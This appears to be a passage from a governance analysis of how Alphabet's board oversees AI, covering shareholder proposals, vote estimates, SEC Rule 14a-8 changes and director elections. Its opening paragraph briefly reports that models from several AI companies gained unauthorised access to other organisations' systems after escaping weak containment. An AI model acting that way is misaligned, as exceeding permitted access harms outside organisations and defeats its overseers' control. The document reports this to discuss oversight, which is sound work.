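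Not For Private Gain reports that in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after being left in environments that did not contain them. It describes OpenAI's incident as the most serious. The three companies oversee AI in different ways, and none of their arrangements prevented such an incident, which suggests that structure alone is not enough. The incidents do not show that a dedicated committee makes accidents more likely, since OpenAI might have had more of them without its committee.

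A board's formal powers may also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors objected. An independent review found that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety. Still, directors who try to block a profitable model could meet the same resistance, whichever committee they sit on.

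Comparing the companies statistically would be difficult because only a few build frontier models and most of the arrangements described here have changed since 2024. A company that takes safety seriously is also more likely both to create a committee and to hire good testers, so a better safety record would not prove that the committee was responsible. Incident counts could mislead too, because a company that looks harder for problems will find more of them.

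Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in the annual public report that the restructuring agreements require, when its committee halted or delayed a model and how the company informed the committee of incidents. If several companies published the same information, outsiders could at least see whether directors with different powers received different warnings and whether they acted on them.

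## Shareholder proposals to put AI in a committee charter

Since 2020, shareholders have put four proposals to Alphabet on how its board oversees human rights, harm to the public or AI, and all four failed. The latest, which would have made the Audit Committee responsible for AI, won 3.7% of the votes in June 2026. Page and Brin have enough votes to defeat any proposal, but most other shareholders also opposed this one.

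SEC Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders who meet ownership requirements place a proposal in the company's proxy statement, next to the board's reply. The four proposals were requests, so the board could have declined to act even if a majority had voted for them.

### The proposals of 2020, 2023 and 2024

In 2020 investors from Britain, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands asked the board to create a committee on human rights risk. They gave their reasons in Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (labelled 2019, but written for the 2020 meeting). (An exempt solicitation is a public letter that urges shareholders to vote a certain way without collecting their votes.) The investors were worried about privacy, hate speech and Project Maven, Google's AI work for the US military. They could not tell when the board became involved in such matters, or whether the directors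 had the time and expertise to deal with them. A new committee would at least have its own public charter.

The board replied that Google already followed international human rights standards. The investors answered that this left out Alphabet's other companies, such as Waymo. The proposal failed, but at about the same time the board added civil and human rights to the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter. That change is the closest the board has come to granting any of these requests, though the timing doesn't prove that the proposal caused it. The board removed the wording in October 2025.

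The proponents of the 2023 proposal wanted an independent assessment of how well the Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw risks to public well-being, "above and beyond legal compliance" (ICCR, 2023). They pointed to privacy settlements, including one for $391.5 million with 40 state attorneys general, and to Google's treatment of researchers who had raised concerns about AI. The assessors might have recommended training for directors, more access to outside experts or a separate risk committee. The board opposed the proposal, which won 8.4% of the vote. One supporter, the asset manager Anima, wanted more information on how Alphabet managed its risks, according to *Performance Review of Audit and Compliance Committee at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page in the database of the investor network PRI. An assessment could have provided this information, whereas a charter amendment would show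 only which committee was responsible for oversight.

In 2024 Trillium Asset Management, an American investment firm, asked the board to make the same committee responsible for Alphabet's AI activities and for ensuring that management fully implemented the AI Principles. Its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024) cited problems with a series of rushed or faulty AI products, including an episode that February in which Pichai called Gemini's output "completely unacceptable". Trillium argued that Alphabet was putting market demands ahead of its principles, and that the board was responsible for balancing the two.

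The board answered that the committee already dealt with AI and that regular reports kept directors involved. Trillium objected that the board was asking shareholders to trust it. It also argued that Alphabet failed all three tests that ISS, which advises investors, had suggested for acceptable oversight: responsibility at board level, a director with AI expertise, or an AI ethics board. Trillium overstated its case, since Alphabet had described oversight by both the board and the committee, and Chávez has a doctorate in AI. But Trillium was right that shareholders had little beyond Alphabet's word for how the oversight worked.

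The proposal won 7.4% of the vote, according to PRI's page on it. EdenTree, one investor that supported it, reasoned that it would merely codify work the committee was already doing. The board had cited that existing work as a reason to vote against the proposal.

### The 2026 proposal and the board's answer

The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian organisation, filed the 2026 proposal for the Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada. Two larger investors, Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension, joined the proposal, according to SHARE (2026). They asked the board to amend the Audit Committee's charter so that the committee would formally oversee the responsible development and deployment of AI, including risks to human rights. The committee would bring the full board any matters it considered significant.

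The proponents' case has four premises:

1. Alphabet's AI creates serious risks for the public and the company.
2. No committee's charter covers AI, and since October 2025 none covers human rights.
3. Without a written duty, shareholders cannot be sure that directors monitor these risks or that serious problems reach them.
4. A charter amendment would correct this without making the board less flexible.

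In its opposing statement, Alphabet accepted most of the first two premises and disputed the others. It argued that the full board already oversees AI, and that regular discussion among all directors ensures "clear accountability". The Risk, Audit and Compensation Committees support the board, with the Compensation Committee overseeing AI talent. Alphabet also argued that broad categories in the charters let the committees be "nimble and flexible" as risks change, and that the directors' expertise makes more specific wording unnecessary.

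### Whether the charters leave a gap

Both sides agree that the risks are serious. Alphabet told investors in its annual report that its AI tools may harm human rights, privacy and employment. The proponents' examples are less persuasive. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), its longer case for the proposal, cites a $68 million settlement over recordings made by Google Assistant, but Alphabet earns that much profit in less than five hours. It also cites the lawsuit that led to the Risk Committee, but that lawsuit was about antitrust. Neither the notice nor the proposal mentions tests for dangerous capabilities, which are one of the best reasons for directors to pay attention.

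The second premise is correct, and Alphabet describes the broad wording as a deliberate choice.

The dispute is therefore mainly about the third premise. The board is right that all ten directors are responsible for AI, but accountability also requires that people outside the board can tell whether particular directors did a particular job. Shareholders can check whether the Audit Committee reviewed Alphabet's quarterly earnings, because its charter gives it that task, but they have no comparable standard for AI. Alphabet bases the full board's responsibility on its governance guidelines, which refer to business strategy, product innovation and policy matters, and so cover AI only by interpretation.

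SHARE acknowledged that the board's statement opposing the proposal was the first since the reorganisation to explain which directors oversee AI, but said that comments "prompted by a shareholder proposal" are no substitute for a written duty. The criticism is fair because the board can describe its arrangements differently next year without amending anything.

The proposal would have done less about escalation than SHARE suggested, because it set out how the committee would pass matters to the full board but did not require management to tell the committee anything. The committee would have had a clearer duty to ask about dangerous test results, but no right to be told about them before a release.

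On the fourth premise, the board's argument about flexibility is weak. A charter can name AI and still let the committee take up any other subject. The board listed human rights, privacy and sustainability in a charter for about five years, and it has not explained how that list prevented directors from responding to new risks. Its argument about expertise doesn't address the proponents' concern either, because even if the directors know a great deal about AI, shareholders can still ask which of them has to use that knowledge.

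But the proponents chose the wrong committee. By 2026 the Risk Committee oversaw legal, policy and reputational risk, while the Audit Committee had kept finance and infrastructure. The proposal would have given the Audit Committee "public policy and regulatory risks pertaining to AI", which fit the Risk Committee's job much better. Because the Risk Committee is not responsible for matters that another committee oversees directly, the change could also have created a new gap by relieving it of overseeing compliance with AI laws. In its notice, SHARE argued for naming AI in the "relevant" charters, but shareholders were voting on the Audit Committee's charter.

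The proponents also overstated how common such charters are. SHARE cited Glass Lewis in writing that 63% of S&P 100 companies had assigned AI to a committee. That figure covers only the companies that disclosed board oversight of AI, so the true proportion is about a third. SHARE's better evidence came from individual companies, such as Microsoft and Accenture, whose committee charters mention AI by name.

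### Whether a written duty would expose directors

In 2024 Trillium Asset Management suggested that Alphabet's board might be resisting explicit AI oversight in order to limit directors' liability. Trillium offered no direct evidence and called this only a possibility. The idea is plausible, since Katz and McIntosh suggest that boards take the risk of liability into account.

A written duty would make neglect easier to prove. Suppose the Risk Committee's charter required it to review AI safety twice a year, and three years of minutes contained no reference to the subject. Shareholders could argue that the members had known about the duty and ignored it. Without the duty, the members could reply that the subject was the full board's responsibility.

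The shareholders would still have to prove bad faith, which is hard, as the failed claim against SolarWinds' directors showed. A charter creates little risk of liability for a director who reads the reports but makes a poor judgment.

A written duty to oversee AI could protect directors who carry it out, because Delaware judges tend to dismiss oversight claims when a responsible committee receives regular reports. Leaving AI out of the charters did not keep any director out of the lawsuit over Google's training data.

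Fear of liability is therefore a poor reason for a diligent board to oppose the change. Trillium's point about elections is stronger. If three directors had an explicit duty to oversee AI, shareholders dissatisfied with that oversight would know whom to vote against.

### How outside shareholders voted

Alphabet reported the results of the 2026 meeting in a Form 8-K filed on 11 June. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of that filing, gives about 461 million votes for the proposal and 11.86 billion against. With abstentions, which count in the total, shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes, so support was:

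461 million ÷ 12.37 billion = 3.7%

Class B shares account for 8.36 billion votes. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so the analysis assumes that holders voted every Class B share and voted all of them against the proposal. Removing those votes leaves 4.01 billion:

461 million ÷ (12.37 billion − 8.36 billion) = 11.5%

This method gives the highest possible figure for outside support, although the analysis calls it conservative. If some Class B holders voted for the proposal, fewer of the 461 million votes came from other shareholders. If some did not vote, the other shareholders cast more than 4.01 billion votes, and 461 million would be a smaller share of them. Directors and executives own about 92% of the Class B shares. If none of the other Class B holders voted, outside support would have been about 10%.

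The calculation also shows that the official percentages are a poor measure of outside support. Even if all the other shareholders who voted had supported the proposal, it would have received only 32%. The 3.7% result is therefore less weak than it looks, but nearly nine in ten outside votes still did not support the proposal.

Of the four other proposals connected with AI, three did better, as the table shows. The last column uses the same method.

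| Request to Alphabet in 2026 | Votes in favour | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the risks of misusing data in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Commission an assessment of how to reduce AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Disclose more about climate goals, given the power that data centres use | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Put AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

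The board opposed all five proposals. In reply to the one about data, it pointed to an internal system that records where the data behind each of Alphabet's AI models comes from. More than a third of outside votes supported that proposal, which came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group.

### Why most of them voted no

Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) offers two explanations for the 3.7%: investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proponent has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution, and they may worry about audit committees taking on too many new subjects. Glass Lewis knows investors well because it advises them on voting, but it presents these explanations as interpretations and does not quote investors' reasons.

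The first explanation fits the table fairly well. The two most popular requests would have produced information and left the directors free to organise their own work. But the request for a report on water would also have produced information, and it received the least support, so the subject evidently matters too.

Many outside shareholders have been willing to oppose Alphabet's board on voting rights and AI. A proposal to give every share one vote won 31.1% of the vote, or an estimated 96% excluding Class B shares. SHARE (2025) reported that more than 48% of independent shareholders had voted in 2024 for an assessment of how Google's AI-driven advertising affects human rights. Shareholders seem more willing to let the directors decide how to divide their work among committees, especially when the company says that all of them are involved.

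The worry about workload is reasonable at Alphabet, where the Audit Committee is already the busiest committee. The Risk Committee has the same three members, but giving it the duty to oversee AI would have kept AI off the agenda of meetings about the accounts.

The proposal probably lost some votes by naming the Audit Committee, since an investor could want AI in a charter but not in that committee's. That may partly explain why so few supported it, even though 49% of US investors in an earlier Glass Lewis survey had wanted AI oversight written into a charter or similar document. The survey also didn't weight responses by shareholding, and respondents could agree with a general principle without committing to anything.

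It is harder to say how much the choice of committee contributed to the fall in support for the charter proposal from 7.4% in 2024, when the Audit and Compliance Committee still oversaw legal and reputational risk. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell more steeply over the same period, from 21.4% to 7.6%, according to Glass Lewis, although the mix of proposals changed from year to year. The charter proposal may simply have lost support along with the rest.

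### Whether the proposal can return

Alphabet could refuse to include a similar proposal in its next few proxy statements. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one if the latest vote took place within the previous three calendar years and support was too low. The minimum depends on how often shareholders have voted on the subject in the previous five calendar years:

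- 5% after one vote
- 15% after two votes
- 25% after three or more.

The 2026 proposal fell short of the lowest of these thresholds, and the 2024 vote probably raises the requirement to 15%. Alphabet could therefore exclude a similar proposal through its 2029 meeting. It doesn't have to, and it sought to exclude only one proposal in each of the last two years. Proponents could also submit a proposal on a different subject, such as a request for a report on whether directors receive dangerous-capability results before a release. Alphabet might argue that this proposal was also about board oversight of AI and could be excluded.

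The SEC's staff would no longer help settle that argument. Companies used to ask the staff to confirm that they could leave a proposal out. In November 2025 the staff stopped giving a view on most of these requests, and on 14 August 2026 it stopped responding to them altogether (Grannis, Mainoo et al., 2026, *SEC Further Modifies Its Rule 14a-8 Response Process*). A company that excludes a proposal must still notify the SEC and the proponent (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Withdraws Indefinitely from the Shareholder Proposal Process*), but a proponent who disagrees may have to sue. Amazon's experience suggests that this favours companies. Shareholders voted on four of the twelve proposals it tried to exclude in 2025, but on none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026.

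On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, but this was not a final decision. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the agency now believes the rule exceeds its authority under federal law and wants to leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. The public had 60 days to comment after the proposal's official publication.

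The SEC is not known to have adopted the change. Investors were still preparing to lobby Congress against it on 1 December (McRitchie, 2026, *Lobby Day*). Experts expect that opponents could challenge a final rule in court and perhaps have it paused (Webb and Gambetta, 2026, *SEC shareholder proposal changes*). Rule 14a-8 remains in force, but its future beyond the 2027 annual meetings is doubtful.

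If the SEC rescinds the rule, Alphabet's shareholders may have to rely on whatever rights its bylaws give them. They could still raise a proposal at the meeting by following those bylaws, but Alphabet might not have to print it in the proxy statement. The SEC also wants to let companies decide how to vote on such proposals for shareholders who return a proxy without opting out. Alphabet's management would presumably cast those votes against a proposal on AI oversight, making outside support look even lower.

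Rescission would remove an occasion on which Alphabet's board has to answer its critics in public. Alphabet published its fullest account of how directors oversee AI because SHARE's proposal required a reply. Rescission would not change the results of shareholder votes at Alphabet, since the founders already decide them.

### Other ways to put pressure on the board

Shareholders can vote against individual directors without filing a proposal. The table gives each director's support in the last two elections. The final column removes the Class B votes, assuming all were in favour, so actual support among outside shareholders may have been higher.

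| Director | Committees | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hennessy | Governance (chair) | 83.4% | 85.0% | 53.8% |
| Arnold | Governance | 90.0% | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| Doerr | Compensation | 85.2% | 91.8% | 74.7% |
| Washington | Compensation (chair); Audit; Risk | 88.6% | 94.6% | 83.3% |
| Shriram | Compensation | 88.8% | 95.1% | 84.8% |
| Page | Executive (chair) | 80.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
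| Brin | Executive | 98.0% | 98.0% | 93.9% |
| Ferguson | Audit (chair); Risk (chair) | 99.0% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Pichai | Executive | 98.8% | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| Chávez | Audit; Risk | 99.3% | 98.9% | 96.7% |

Committee seats explain the opposition better than long tenure, which *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives as the cause. Arnold, who joined in 2019, received less support than Shriram, who joined in 1998. The two members of the Governance Committee had the least support, perhaps because investors blame that committee for the unequal voting rights. The members of the Compensation Committee had the next lowest support, in a year when an estimated 59% of outside votes did not support Alphabet's executive pay.

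Ferguson and Chávez, who sit on the Risk Committee but on neither of those two, received the most support of any independent directors. Washington probably received less because of her role in setting pay. Shareholders have therefore not used these elections to protest risk oversight.

Shareholders could start by announcing, before the next meeting, that they will vote against Ferguson unless the Risk Committee takes on a written duty to oversee AI. They might also oppose Hennessy, who develops the board's agendas, on the same condition. The announcement matters because the vote itself doesn't record their reason.

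Such a campaign could embarrass a director but not remove one. A nominee who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, but no nominee with the founders' support will fail. The Class B votes also make the protest look much smaller. If Ferguson's support among outside shareholders fell from 95% to 70%, his official result would fall only from 98.5% to about 90%. Directors who care about their reputations would probably still notice, particularly if large investors explained their votes.

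A&O Shearman's *SEC ends shareholder proposal no action relief process* says investors might respond to excluded proposals with more aggressive methods, including litigation and proxy contests, in which shareholders nominate rival directors. A contest at Alphabet would fail if both founders opposed it. A lawsuit could force the board to act, as the antitrust settlement did, but only after something had gone wrong. Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can also ask to inspect the board's minutes.

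Private talks take less work than a proposal, but Alphabet can decline them. In November 2019, more than 80 institutional investors managing or advising on nearly $10 trillion asked for a dialogue on human rights, and Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge reported that the company refused. Alphabet now tells shareholders that it actively seeks their views and passes them to the board. Investors could test this by asking for one specific change, such as a rule requiring management to tell the Risk Committee about a dangerous model before release.

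The most fundamental remedy would be equal voting rights. Shareholders have proposed this repeatedly, with little change in the result. The proposal won about 30.7% of the vote in 2023, based on the totals in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), and 31.1% in 2026. Outside shareholders could have delivered at most about 32% in 2026, so almost all the votes that could be won without the founders were already in favor.
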